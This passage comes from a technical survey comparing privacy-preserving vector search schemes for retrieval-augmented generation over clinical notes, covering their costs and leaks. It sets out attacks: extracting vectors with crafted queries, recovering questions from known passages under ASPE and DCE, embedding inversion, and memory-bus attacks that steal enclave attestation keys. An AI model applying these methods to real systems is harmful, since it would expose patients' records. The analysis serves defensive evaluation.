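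Both systems assume that the corpus is public. If the publisher of the clinical reference used Amora, a dishonest customer could extract the reference's vectors with Kurilenko's trick of sending $(1,0,0,\ldots,0)$ in place of a question. A single request would return the first coordinate of all 82,000 vectors in a partition. Recovering every vector of a collection like MS MARCO would take 768 requests for each of the 107 partitions, about as many in total as 9,000 ordinary questions use. The publisher could limit the number of questions per customer, but it could not distinguish these requests from real questions.

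### Moving the records after every read

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) suits the clinic's own notes better, because the server only stores ciphertexts. In Ring ORAM, a version described by Rathee and colleagues, the server arranges its storage as a binary tree of buckets, each holding several encrypted blocks, some real and some dummies. The client assigns each block to a random leaf and records the assignments in a private list, the position map. A block can be in any bucket on the path from the root to its leaf, or in the stash, a small store on the client.

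Suppose the client wants note 4, which its position map assigns to leaf 5. The client reads one block from every bucket between the root and leaf 5. One block is note 4 and the rest are dummies, but the server can't tell them apart. The client puts note 4 in its stash and assigns it a new random leaf, say leaf 2. It writes blocks from the stash back into the tree on a fixed schedule that does not depend on what it has read.

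The next time the client wants note 4, it reads the path to leaf 2, and after that perhaps the path to leaf 7. The server sees three unrelated random paths, as it would for three different notes, so it cannot count how often the clinic uses a note or tell which notes the clinic reads together. The client must still make the same number of reads for every question, because a varying number could reveal information.

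This protection multiplies the traffic. Rathee and colleagues estimate that Ring ORAM transfers at least three blocks per tree level for each block the client wants, including transfers needed to write blocks back. For a tree of 20 million blocks, which has about 24 levels, that comes to more than 70 blocks.

Compass, a system by Zhu and colleagues, stores an HNSW graph this way. The client computes the distances and uses compressed copies of the vectors to choose which records to fetch. Fetching several at once keeps the search to about eight or nine round trips. The server can see when each question arrives and how much data it stores, but not the question, the notes or the path.

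Rathee and colleagues avoid the network traffic in Onyx by moving the ORAM client to the provider's machine. It runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The index stays on an ordinary disk outside it. Two changes make the disk reads cheaper:

- Each bucket in the tree has eight branches in place of two, so a tree for 20 million blocks has about eight levels.
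- During the walk, Onyx reads only the links and a compressed vector for each record. It then discards most of the candidates and reads full vectors only for the rest.

Onyx answers about 70 questions per second over an index of 20 million Wikipedia passages, using one processor core and 4 GB of memory. In the same kind of environment, Compass needs at least four cores and eight times the disk resources to answer about 50 per second.

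Onyx hides the path from someone who watches the disk, but not necessarily from someone who can watch the memory. The search uses compressed vectors in memory to choose its next step, and the order in which it reads them depends on the question. Rathee and colleagues exclude memory access patterns and attacks on the processor from their threat model. Xu and colleagues protect memory accesses inside trusted hardware, but their system, ObliSC, searches groups of similar vectors rather than a graph.

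### Adding noise and letting the server watch

*MESS* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the server see the whole path but is designed to limit what the server can learn from it. The client converts each vector into a short string of bits, so that similar vectors get similar strings, and flips each bit with probability $p$. It uploads these noisy codes with encrypted copies of the original vectors. The server builds ordinary HNSW graphs from the codes and searches them by counting differing bits. It then returns thousands of encrypted candidates, which the client decrypts and ranks exactly.

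One noisy graph gives poor results, so the client puts each record into 16 of 64 graphs, with a different conversion and fresh noise in each. On a standard collection of image vectors, going from one graph per record to 16 raised recall from 57.0% to 95.7%. The extra graphs also give the server 16 noisy readings of every vector, although different keys and conversions make it harder to match them. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the server could still match them, and their proof allows for it.

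The proof uses a form of differential privacy. If the codes of two questions differ in $d$ bits, then anything the server sees is at most

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}$$

times as likely for one question as for the other. The path adds no further leakage, because the server computes it from the noisy codes alone. That argument is sound, but the codes themselves reveal a lot. For $p=0.08$, the factor is 11.5 for one differing bit and about 40 billion for ten. The guarantee therefore makes it hard to distinguish two almost identical questions, but it says practically nothing about whether the server can distinguish a question about a rash from one about flu.

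The provider could also learn the topics directly if it knew the embedding model. Cui and colleagues already assume that it knows how the client converts vectors into codes, so it could embed "HIV treatment", convert the result and search the index itself. The notes would still be encrypted, but the provider would know roughly which ones matched, and could compare the doctor's questions with the same codes. Enough noise to prevent this would also ruin the clinic's own searches.

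The server could easily tell which questions repeat, although Cui and colleagues write that it cannot link them. The client reuses one noisy code for a repeated question, which stops the server from averaging out the noise, and adds a little fresh noise each time. If the fresh noise flips 8% of the bits in each code, two codes for the same question still agree in about 85% of their bits, whereas unrelated codes agree in about half. With 128-bit codes, that is about 109 matching bits compared with 64.

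### Speed and accuracy

The figures below are for MS MARCO, except those for Onyx, which are for the 20 million Wikipedia passages. MRR is the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer. Where a cell gives two times, the first is for a fast local network and the second for a slower wide-area one.

| System | Who compares the vectors | Round trips | Seconds per question | Accuracy | What the server still learns |
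|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacmann | Client | 24 | 1.56 | MRR 0.240 | The corpus, and the time of each question |
| Amora | Server under encryption, then client | 5 | 1.77 | MRR 0.253 | The corpus, and the time of each question |
| Compass | Client | 9 | 0.61 or 7.76 | Close to unencrypted search | Corpus size and the time of each question |
| Onyx | Trusted hardware | 1 | 0.012 | Recall@10 of 90% | Time and type of each request, perhaps memory accesses |
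| MESS | Server on noisy codes, then client | 1 | 0.13 or 6.00 | MRR 0.362 | Noisy codes, links and paths |

MESS is probably not more accurate than Amora by the margin in the table. Different groups tested the two systems, and the score depends heavily on the embedding model and the choice of questions.

The comparison of times for Pacmann and Amora is biased toward Pacmann, because Wang and colleagues count 50 milliseconds for each round trip but no time for transferring data. Pacmann exchanges 405 MB per question and Amora 7.5 MB. Over the 400-megabit connection that Cui and colleagues simulate for their wide-area tests, the transfers would take about eight seconds for Pacmann and 0.15 seconds for Amora. Pacmann can transfer part of its data between questions, but Amora would still very likely be faster.

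MESS may be able to run faster than the six seconds measured. It returns 18 MB per question, which should take less than half a second to transfer at 400 megabits per second, so something other than bandwidth must have slowed the test. A better implementation might remove most of the delay. Compass has less room to improve because its 227 MB per question would take 4.5 seconds to transfer even at the full 400 megabits per second.

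The clinic with 10,000 notes can score them all and doesn't need any of these systems. A hospital group with millions of notes could use Compass if its connection to the provider is fast. Over a slow connection, it would have to wait several seconds per question, accept what MESS leaks, or trust the provider's hardware.

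## Can distorted vectors or trusted hardware replace homomorphic encryption?

Homomorphic encryption, private information retrieval and oblivious RAM all change how the server searches, which makes them slow. Two other approaches are faster. The client can distort each vector with a secret key before uploading it, so that the server runs an ordinary index over the distorted copies. Or the server can search readable vectors inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of isolated hardware that Onyx uses.

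Supporters of distortion say it suits people who rent storage because they have little hardware of their own. Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption*, argue that homomorphic encryption is impractical for real-time RAG. Their distortion adds 15 milliseconds to the 80 needed to embed 128 texts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data*, want the client only to encrypt the question and receive the results. The server can keep using a graph index at close to ordinary speed. Small distortions can also defeat embedding inversion, which may be enough if only the wording of the notes is sensitive.

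### Scale and perturb

The best-known method is SAP (Scale-And-Perturb), from Fuchsbauer, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Distance-Comparison-Preserving Symmetric Encryption*. The client multiplies each vector $e$ by a secret factor $s$ and adds a random vector $\lambda$:

$$e'=s\,e+\lambda,\qquad \|\lambda\|\le \frac{s\beta}{4}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $s=10$ and $\beta=0.4$, the noise has a length of at most 1. Scaling the vector $(0.6,\,0.8)$ by $s$ gives $(6,\,8)$, and adding noise of $(0.3,\,-0.5)$ gives $(6.3,\,7.5)$. The client encrypts questions the same way, with fresh noise each time.

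The server then compares distances between the distorted vectors directly. Each distance involves two vectors, so the noise changes a distance by at most $s\beta/2$ and the difference between two distances by at most $s\beta$. If one passage is closer to the question than another by more than $\beta$, it stays closer after encryption, but smaller differences can reverse.

Kermarrec and colleagues measured the effect of noise on retrieval from 8.8 million passages. Recall@10 was 0.93 without noise, 0.82 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.70 at $\beta=1$. Unencrypted search also reached about 0.93, so the clustered index accounts for the initial 0.07 loss from perfect recall.

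Their speed figures for SAP come from $\beta=0$, where the vectors get no noise and are only scaled by a secret factor. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 removes that factor, and Kermarrec and colleagues label this setting "no privacy". They point out that noise does not slow the search, because the server does the same work on the noisy vectors. But a clinic that wanted to recover the neighbours lost to noise would have to fetch extra candidates and rank them again.

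### What the noise hides

When there is noise, dividing by the length gives an approximation of the original vector. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so the noise is almost always close to its maximum length, which is $\beta/4$ times the vector's length. At $\beta=1$, the rescaled vector still has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original.

That change has little effect on a search but a large effect on vec2text, the inversion attack. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* tested the attack on scientific abstracts cut to 32 tokens, at several levels of per-coordinate noise. The second column below gives the $\beta$ at which SAP's noise would have about the same length. ROUGE-1 measures shared words and BLEU measures shared phrases, both from 0 to 1. NDCG@10 is the same ranking score as in the PIR-RAG tests.

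| Noise per coordinate | Comparable $\beta$ in SAP | ROUGE-1 of the reconstruction | BLEU of the reconstruction | NDCG@10 of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.243 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.242 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.230 |
| 0.02 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.206 |

Noise at $\beta\approx1$ ruins word-for-word reconstruction and hardly affects the ranking of relevant documents, so its supporters have a point. Recall fell more in Kermarrec and colleagues' test, partly because their 8.8 million passages lie much closer together than the 4,131 documents used here, and partly because recall counts every lost neighbour, including irrelevant ones. But the reconstruction attack had been trained only on clean vectors, and an attacker who trained it on noisy ones would probably recover more.

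Noise does little to stop someone who wants to know what the texts are about rather than their exact wording. A thief who knows the embedding model can rescale the stolen vectors, embed "HIV" and search them for the closest matches. The thief's results would probably be slightly better than the clinic's own, because the thief adds no noise to the query.

The server can also still identify which notes are similar. Random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. For two notes with a squared distance of 0.36 (a cosine of 0.82), noise at $\beta=1$ raises the squared distance to about 0.485, give or take 0.02, and the server can subtract the constant part.

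Questions are more exposed than notes because the client encrypts them repeatedly. Kermarrec and colleagues point out that a server can average out the noise across many similar queries. Averaging 25 encryptions of one question cuts the noise to a fifth, so $\beta=1$ protects it no better than $\beta=0.2$ would protect a question encrypted once.

Fuchsbauer and colleagues prove that SAP prevents one form of membership inference. They also prove that it resists attacks based on how often values occur, but only for vectors drawn independently from a normal distribution. A clinic's notes cluster around patients and conditions, so the second result does not directly apply to them.

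A commercial product, IronCore Labs' Cloaked AI, already uses SAP, although *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes encrypted vector search as absent from industrial deployments. According to IronCore Labs' *How It Works*, Cloaked AI also shuffles the vectors' coordinates into a secret order and uses separate secrets for each segment of data, such as one customer's vectors. The shuffle stops a thief from embedding "HIV" and searching the stolen vectors for matches. But it leaves all distances between vectors unchanged, and someone who knew the text of a few dozen stored passages could probably work out the order by matching each coordinate's values across them.

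### ASPE and the problem with exact scores

Noise makes the search less accurate, so some designers have looked for a secret transformation that keeps the ranking exact. The classic attempt is asymmetric scalar-product-preserving encryption (ASPE), which *Secure k-NN as a Service Over Encrypted Data in Multi-User Setting* (2018) credits to Wong and others. Its key is an invertible matrix $M$. The client appends $-\tfrac12\|p\|^2$ to each passage vector $p$ and multiplies the result by $M$. It appends 1 to each question vector $q$ and multiplies that by $M^{-1}$ and a random positive number $r$. The matrices cancel when the server takes the dot product:

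$$\text{score}=r\left(p\cdot q-\tfrac12\|p\|^2\right).$$

The nearest passage gets the highest score, but an attacker who knows enough of the stored passages can also use their scores to solve for the question's vector $q$. The score of a passage $p$ is $r(p\cdot q-\tfrac{1}{2}\|p\|^2)$, where $r$ is a positive number the attacker doesn't know. Suppose the attacker knows that three stored passages are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, and that their scores are 0.2, 0.6 and −2.2. The first and third scores add up to $-r$, so $r=2$. The first two scores then give $q=(0.6,\,0.8)$.

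Liu and colleagues show that an attacker who knows $d+2$ passages can recover a question, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, even if the scheme disguises its scores with a random scale and shift. For 768 coordinates, that is 770 passages. With $d+2$ recovered questions, the attacker can work out every other stored vector. Taking logarithms or exponentials of the scores doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can reverse the function. Squaring the scores raises the number of known passages needed to $0.5d^2+2.5d+3$, or about 297,000. A large hospital group could have that many passages, but a small clinic stores fewer.

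Some attacks need no known passages. *Ciphertext-Only Attack on a Secure k-NN Computation on Cloud* (2024) describes how researchers used a statistical method for separating mixed signals to break the original scheme from its ciphertexts alone. It also presents an attack on a later variant.

### A graph built on distorted vectors

Liu and colleagues combine SAP with an exact comparison method of their own, distance comparison encryption (DCE). The data owner encrypts every vector with both methods, builds an HNSW graph from the SAP versions and uploads everything. The server answers a question in two stages:

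1. It walks the graph in the ordinary way, using the SAP vectors, and collects more candidates than the client needs.
2. It compares the candidates exactly, using their DCE ciphertexts, and returns the record numbers of the best ones.

For vectors with 768 coordinates, the client sends about 28 KB and receives 40 bytes for ten results. Each exact comparison takes about 3,100 multiplications, compared with 38 million in an earlier scheme that Liu and colleagues examine. The two sets of ciphertexts take about nine times the space of the original vectors.

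The server can see from the graph roughly which notes are neighbours. Liu and colleagues choose enough noise that the first stage finds only about half of the true neighbours, and argue that an attacker therefore has a 50% chance of guessing a neighbour correctly. That still gives the attacker a lot of information, because a random guess at one of the ten nearest among a million vectors would be right once in 100,000 tries.

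DCE has a more serious weakness. To compare passages $o$ and $p$, the server computes

$$Z_{op}=2\,r_o\,r_p\,r_q\,(D_o-D_p),$$

where $D_o$ and $D_p$ are the squared distances to the question, and $r_o$, $r_p$ and $r_q$ are secret positive numbers. The sign of $Z_{op}$ shows which passage is closer. Liu and colleagues' proof relies on the secret multipliers to make $Z_{op}$ look random. But each passage keeps the same multiplier in every comparison, so the server can solve for it. For any three passages $o$, $p$ and $t$, the differences $D_o-D_p$, $D_p-D_t$ and $D_t-D_o$ add up to zero, and therefore

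$$r_t\,Z_{op}+r_o\,Z_{pt}+r_p\,Z_{to}=0.$$

The server knows all three $Z$ values. Two different questions give two such equations, which are normally enough to find the ratios between the three multipliers. Dividing out the multipliers gives the exact differences in distance, up to one unknown factor per question. Liu and colleagues' own theorem about ASPE shows that this is enough information to break the scheme. With about 770 known passages, the server could again recover the questions, and then the corpus. The range-filtered search by Wang, Zhang and colleagues uses the same comparison, so it has the same weakness.

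### CAPRISE and noise on the question

Ye and colleagues want to hide how the stored notes resemble each other while still letting the server rank them for a question. Their system, ppRAG, uses a variant of SAP called CAPRISE that divides the noise unevenly:

| Largest possible noise | SAP | CAPRISE |
|---|---|---|
| In a question | $s\beta/4$ | $s\beta/8$ |
| In a stored vector | $s\beta/4$ | $3s\beta/8$ |
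| In the distance from a question to a stored vector | $s\beta/2$ | $s\beta/2$ |
| In the distance between two stored vectors | $s\beta/2$ | $3s\beta/4$ |

The third row is the same for both, so CAPRISE keeps SAP's guarantee for searches. It drops the guarantee for distances between stored vectors, but dropping the guarantee does not hide those distances. Ye and colleagues tested $\beta=0.2$, which moves each stored vector by at most 7.5% of its length. At that setting, the server could still measure a squared distance of 0.36 between two notes to within about 0.005. In their tests, CAPRISE scrambled the ranking of stored vectors more than SAP did, but groups of similar notes can still be easy to see when the ranking is scrambled.

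Vec2text's BLEU score fell from 83 to 12 out of 100 under CAPRISE, although about half the words still matched. Some of the drop may come from CAPRISE's scaling, because Vec2text was trained on vectors of length 1 and the scaling factor in this test was 3. An attacker could easily undo the scaling by dividing out this factor first, but Ye and colleagues don't describe an attacker who does so.

ppRAG also shifts the question's vector before encrypting it, using a method from RemoteRAG, a 2024 system by Cheng and others. RemoteRAG suits the publisher's clinical reference, because its server can read the documents. The server uses the shifted vector to choose candidates, then scores them against the real question under partially homomorphic encryption. RemoteRAG therefore reduces the amount of homomorphic computation but does not replace it.

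A larger shift requires more candidates to cover the true top ten. For 100,000 vectors with 768 coordinates, Ye and colleagues need 108 candidates after a shift of 0.02 and 571 after a shift of 0.033. These numbers come from the shift, although *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* attributes them to CAPRISE's own noise.

The shift provides a form of differential privacy that weakens with distance, as in MESS. Here the limit for two questions at distance $x$ is a factor of $e^{\varepsilon x}$. The standard noise for this guarantee averages $n/\varepsilon$ in length in $n$ dimensions, so an average shift of 0.033 with 768 coordinates corresponds to $\varepsilon\approx23{,}000$. For two questions only 0.01 apart, the limit is then about $e^{230}$, which is too large to give any practical protection. The shifted vector has a cosine of more than 0.999 with the original, so it still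 reveals the question's topic.

Ye and colleagues add the shift to stop the server from analysing repeated questions, but the server can average the shift out over the repeats. Reusing one shifted vector for every repeat would prevent the averaging but make the repeats easier to recognise.

### Storing questions in place of documents

The defence in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* avoids storing a document's own vector. Instead, a language model writes ten questions that the document could answer, and the database stores the embeddings of those questions in random order. The user's question gets no protection and reaches the server as an ordinary vector.

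On ten collections, vec2text's reconstructions had an average ROUGE-1 of 0.27 against the original documents. A better-informed attacker gathered the ten most similar vectors, reconstructed a question from each and had a language model piece the document together. This raised the average to 0.34 and the highest score to 0.45. Search quality stayed about the same on most collections, and the largest drop in NDCG@10 was 0.075.

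These scores overstate the privacy because the tests compare the reconstructions only with the documents, not with the generated questions. One generated question is "Does TSPAN7 overexpression reduce tumor burden in multiple myeloma?", which reveals a main finding of the abstract. A clinic's note might lead to a question about whether a named patient developed a rash after starting lamotrigine. Vec2text works best on short texts like this, so the attacker might recover the sensitive fact without recovering any of the note's wording.

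### Searching inside an enclave

Trusted hardware keeps the vectors exact. The server decrypts them only inside an enclave, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's data before it leaves the chip. Kermarrec and colleagues expect searches inside an enclave to run at close to ordinary speed, but the clinic then has to trust the chip maker.

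Before sending any secrets, the clinic can check what the enclave is running through remote attestation:

1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads it into the enclave.
2. The program creates an encryption key pair and attaches the public key to the hash.
3. The processor signs both with a key that the chip maker has certified.
4. The clinic checks the signature, compares the hash with that of a program it has inspected, and uses the public key to send its secrets to the enclave.

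If the signing key is safe, attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded this exact program and that the public key belongs to that program. The program could still have bugs, and someone could have opened the server and attached equipment to its memory.

The enclave also does not hide which memory addresses the program uses. Operating systems manage memory in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and on some designs the provider can see which pages an enclave accesses. A vector with 768 four-byte coordinates fills three quarters of a page, so the provider can identify almost every vector that a graph search visits. Attacks on the processor's cache can reveal finer detail.

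The clinic can avoid this by having the enclave read every vector in the same order for every question. The vectors for the clinic's 10,000 notes would take up about 31 MB. Kermarrec and colleagues' unencrypted search reads roughly that much for each question on their smaller corpus, with a median time of 2.8 milliseconds. The program must also pick the best ten notes and fetch their text without revealing which notes they are through its memory accesses. For larger corpora, an enclave can run oblivious RAM, as Onyx does for its disk.

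Several attacks published in 2025 targeted the connection between processor and memory. Server chips usually encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who places a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket can therefore recognise repeated values. *WireTap* used such a board to extract the attestation key from a server running Intel's SGX enclaves. *Battering RAM* used a board costing about $50 to redirect memory addresses and defeat the protection of both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

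Later that year, *TEE.fail* used less than $1,000 of equipment to extend key extraction to servers with newer DDR5 memory, including those using Intel's TDX. A stolen attestation key is worse than a single compromised server, because whoever has the key can run an ordinary program on an ordinary computer and sign a statement that the program is running in a protected enclave. The clinic's check would succeed, and the clinic would send its secrets to the attacker.

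Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of these products' protections. Such attacks require installing a circuit board, which the provider's own technicians can do but someone who breaks in over the internet cannot.

### Which threats each option answers

| Option | Someone copies the stored data | The provider studies the searches | The provider tampers with the search |
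|---|---|---|---|
| SAP or CAPRISE with noise | The wording is harder to recover, but topics stay searchable | It sees similar notes, results and repeated questions | No protection |
| ASPE or DCE | Known passages can open the corpus if the attacker also has encrypted questions, and plain ASPE falls without them | It sees the exact ranking and can recover questions from known passages | No protection |
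| Noise on the question alone | No protection | It still learns the topic | No protection |
| Shadow Queries | The original wording is hidden, but facts in the generated questions may not be | It can read the question's vector | No protection |
| Enclave | The copy is encrypted | It can't read the contents, but may follow memory accesses | Attestation detects a changed program unless someone has stolen a signing key |

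If the clinic is worried only about a leaked backup, ordinary encryption of the backup is enough. Distorting the vectors makes more sense when the provider must run the search, speed matters and the clinic can accept that the provider learns the topics. An enclave that scans every note is a better choice if the clinic wants to hide the topics from remote intruders and most of the provider's staff. If the clinic also distrusts the people who can open the server, it still needs homomorphic encryption or oblivious RAM run from its own computer.

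## What does the protection cost in time, storage and accuracy?

Published times for one private search range from hundredths of a second to more than four hours. Most can't be compared directly, because each group tested its own system on its own data and hardware. In August 2026, Kermarrec and colleagues removed many of these differences by running four private schemes and an unencrypted baseline over the same clustered index on the same machine.

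### Five schemes on one index

The benchmark uses 1,000 test questions and two sets of passages, the 8.8 million in MS MARCO and a smaller set of 100,000. The index is clustered because three of the schemes cannot search a graph. Every scheme uses the same clusters, so differences in speed come from the cryptography and the code that implements it. The machine has 32 processor cores and answers one question at a time.

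Two of the schemes, EMVP and BNTM, encrypt both the corpus and the question but are not fully homomorphic. The only operation they support on encrypted data is multiplying a stored matrix by a vector, which is all the server needs to score a cluster.

- EMVP turns each vector of 768 numbers into 1,292 coded numbers. The server returns 76 numbers per passage, and the client decodes them into one score. Its security depends on a problem about secret codes that cryptographers introduced together with the scheme, so they have had little time to attack it.
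- BNTM hides the matrix under a random-looking mask. The server returns one number per passage, and the client uses a secret shortcut to remove the mask's effect. It relies on an older and better-studied problem, learning parity with noise, and also lets the client check the server's arithmetic.

The first results column below is for 8.8 million passages at a recall@10 of 0.9. The second is for 100,000 passages, also at about 0.9 for all but Tiptoe. The traffic figures are for 8.8 million passages with 64 clusters searched, which gives a recall of about 0.93. Tiptoe's traffic is an estimate that includes its single-use token.

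| Scheme | Questions per second | Median milliseconds | Traffic per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 48.7 | 2.8 | 3 KB |
| SAP without noise | 53.4 | 2.6 | 6 KB |
| EMVP | 12.0 | 10 | 126 MB |
| BNTM | 1.1 | 44 | 1.6 MB |
| Tiptoe | Never reaches 0.9 | 528, at a recall of 0.28 | 61 MB |

SAP's server does the same work as the unencrypted one, so its 10% speed advantage is probably measurement error. SAP gives no real privacy at this setting, and adding noise would lower its recall. EMVP is about four times slower than unencrypted search. BNTM is 45 times slower than unencrypted search and 11 times slower than EMVP, although Kermarrec and colleagues say it is 45 times slower than EMVP.

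Tiptoe's low recall has two causes. It searches only one cluster, which holds on average 44% of a question's ten true nearest neighbours, so average recall could not exceed 0.44 even with exact scores. It also rounds every coordinate to a few bits. Recall is 0.28 with four bits and 0.11 with three. The published system splits oversized clusters and stores the 20% of vectors closest to a cluster border in two clusters, which should improve recall, but Kermarrec and colleagues turned both features off so that every scheme used the same index.

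They also estimate that Tiptoe would take 46 seconds per question on the full collection, which looks too high. They multiplied the whole measured time, about 506 milliseconds, by 88 because the full collection has 88 times as many passages. Only the server's scan, which took 111 milliseconds, grows that much. The client's work in encrypting the question and unpacking the reply should grow with the number and size of the clusters, about ninefold. Scaling each part separately gives roughly 14 seconds.

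### The missing network

Kermarrec and colleagues conclude that their results refute the belief that cryptographic privacy is impractical for vector search. A fourfold slowdown supports that conclusion for the server's computation. But their latency breakdown, which covers six stages from encoding the question to merging the results, does not include sending data over a network.

Download time matters most for EMVP. It searches 64 clusters of the full collection in 0.12 seconds, but the client must then download 126 MB, which takes ten seconds at 100 megabits per second. At that speed, the clinic would get its answer sooner from BNTM, which needs about two seconds to compute its reply and 0.13 seconds to send it. EMVP is faster only on connections above roughly 500 megabits per second. Raising its recall from 0.93 to 0.97 means searching 256 clusters and increases the download to about 500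 MB.

The client's work also ran on the 32-core server. Decoding takes 56% of EMVP's time and 81% of BNTM's on the smaller collection, and it would take longer on a doctor's laptop. But the BNTM paper describes a faster way to remove the mask, which the benchmark does not include, so BNTM's client time could fall.

The unencrypted baseline is also slower than it needs to be, because ordinary systems can use a graph index. An organisation that replaces a graph index with EMVP may therefore see searches slow by more than a factor of four. All the schemes return only a list of record numbers, so fetching the text privately would add to the overhead.

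The protection is much more practical for a small corpus. In the 100,000-passage test, BNTM's server scored about 11,800 passages per question, taking 43 milliseconds on average and returning a 94 KB reply. The clinic has only 10,000 notes, so it could have every note scored for every question. It would want a cryptographer to check the parameters first, because Kermarrec and colleagues could not certify BNTM's exact level of security.

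### Storage

CKKS takes far more space than EMVP or BNTM. Isozaki and colleagues calculate the size of a CKKS ciphertext from the scheme's parameters. Each ciphertext consists of two polynomials with $n$ coefficients each. The software stores every coefficient as $L$ 8-byte numbers, where $L$ grows with the multiplicative depth, and saving the ciphertext to disk multiplies its size by about 2.5. One ciphertext therefore takes about $2\cdot n\cdot L\cdot 8\cdot 2.5=40\,Ln$ bytes on disk.

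A ciphertext has $n/2$ slots. If the vectors have $R$ coordinates, $R$ ciphertexts hold a block of $n/2$ vectors, and each vector takes up

$$\frac{R\cdot 40\,Ln}{n/2}=80\,LR\ \text{bytes}.$$

The ring size $n$ cancels out. For $L=5$ and $R=128$, this gives about 51 KB per vector, or 71 TB for the 1.39 billion images in the main collection. Stored as ordinary 4-byte numbers, the same 128 coordinates would fill 0.7 TB, so encryption multiplies the storage by 100. The original vectors, with all 512 coordinates, would fill 2.8 TB.

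The next table applies the formula to text embeddings with 768 coordinates and compares it with the benchmark's schemes.

| Form | KB per vector | 8.8 million passages |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted | 3.1 | 27 GB |
| SAP | 6.1 | 54 GB |
| BNTM | 8.2 | 72 GB |
| EMVP | 10.3 | 91 GB |
| CKKS with $L=5$ | 307 | 2.7 TB |

At this rate the clinic's 10,000 notes would need about 3 GB under CKKS, which is manageable. A hospital group with ten million notes would need about 3 TB, and the server would have to read part of it from disk for every question.

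The 71 TB figure may be too high. In the Deep1B test, the server loaded about 75,000 candidate vectors in 1.64 seconds. Isozaki and colleagues say the disk delivers about 1 GB per second, so it could have supplied about 1.6 GB in that time. At 51 KB each, the vectors would total 3.8 GB, but without the factor of 2.5 they would total 1.5 GB. Some of the data may have come from memory, but if the factor is wrong, the full database would need about 28 TB.

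Packing, by contrast, could raise the cost. The formula assumes full blocks of 8,192 vectors, while a leaf cluster holds about 1,400. In the tests, the software gathered each question's candidates and packed them together before encrypting them, but a stored database can't be arranged to suit every question. If the 64 leaves that a question needs lie in 64 different blocks, the server has to load about six times as much data as in the tests. The question would then probably take longer than the measured six seconds, unless a different layout lets one leaf fill its ciphertexts.

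Half of a fresh ciphertext is random data that the server can regenerate from a short seed, which saves space. The owner can also shorten the upload by encrypting the vectors with an ordinary compact cipher and having the server convert them to CKKS without decrypting them. Otherwise, uploading 71 TB over a gigabit connection would take almost a week.

Ordinary vector databases often save space with product quantization, which replaces parts of each vector with short codes that point to entries in a shared codebook. Isozaki and colleagues tried this but abandoned it. Looking up a code is easy on readable data, but under encryption the server has to perform multiplications over the possible entries, which was never faster than scoring the encrypted vectors directly. Letting the client do the lookups took only about 1.2 seconds of server time, but it required publishing the codes. An observer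 could use them to recover 27% of each cluster's nearest neighbours, or 7.5% in a more careful version.

### Accuracy

Encryption itself hardly changes the results. On Deep1B, Isozaki and colleagues found the right image in the top ten for 90.45% of questions under encryption and 90.6% without it. Accuracy suffers mainly from the shortcuts that make the computation affordable, such as shorter vectors and fewer clusters. Their results on the 1.39 billion images show both effects:

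| Coordinates kept | Leaves searched | Right image in top ten | Right image or near-duplicate in top ten | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, unencrypted | 64 | 91.0% | 97.5% | Not measured |
| 256 | 64 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 6.1 |
| 256 | 32 | 85.3% | 88.7% | 4.0 |
| 128 | 64 | 79.2% | 83.9% | 2.7 |
| 128 | 32 | 78.0% | 83.3% | 1.8 |

These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the settings on the same 2,000 questions they used for testing. They call the third column recall@10, but it counts only the single nearest image, so it can't be compared with the benchmark's recall, which counts all ten neighbours.

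Results for the same system vary between research groups, even on the same measure. Tiptoe's mean reciprocal rank was 0.11 in Asi and colleagues' simulation, about 0.13 in its original evaluation and 0.17 when Wang and colleagues measured it on MS MARCO passages. Because the collections differ, a gap of a few hundredths between systems from different papers is little evidence that one is more accurate.

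A doctor cares whether the language model's answer is right, but there is very little evidence on that. Li and colleagues generate answers with Qwen-3, but their main evaluation scores only the retrieval. Gao and colleagues check whether the right documents arrive with every token intact. Kermarrec and colleagues go no further than retrieving the ten record numbers. Retrieval scores are an imperfect substitute for checking the answers. In the image tests, half of the misses in the second row still returned a near-duplicate, and a model given a near-duplicate of the missing passage might answer just as well. Even with perfect recall, the model might answer wrongly if none of the ten nearest passages contains the fact it needs.

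### Why the times run from milliseconds to hours

The table below compares the main systems. "Hidden" in the fourth column means the server can't tell which clusters or records a question needs. The groups that ran the tests reported the times, only some of which include network delay.

| System and number of records | Corpus on the server | Who selects the results | Access pattern | Seconds per question | Traffic per question |
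|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMVP, 8.8 million | Encrypted | Client | Clusters visible | 0.12 on 32 cores | 126 MB |
| BNTM, 8.8 million | Encrypted | Client | Clusters visible | About 2 on 32 cores | 1.6 MB |
| Isozaki and colleagues, 1.39 billion | Encrypted | Client | Clusters visible | About 6 on one graphics processor | Not reported |
| PRAG without client help, 100,000 | Encrypted | Server | Noisy paths visible | 1.29 on 8 virtual cores | 4.1 MB |
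| PRAG with client help, 100,000 | Encrypted | Client | Noisy paths visible | 7.91 on 8 virtual cores | 78.5 MB |
| Compass, 8.8 million | Encrypted | Client | Hidden | 0.61 or 7.76, depending on the network | 227 MB |
| Kurilenko's system, 1 million | Readable | Client | 100 candidates visible | 0.22 for the server's part | 132 KB returned |
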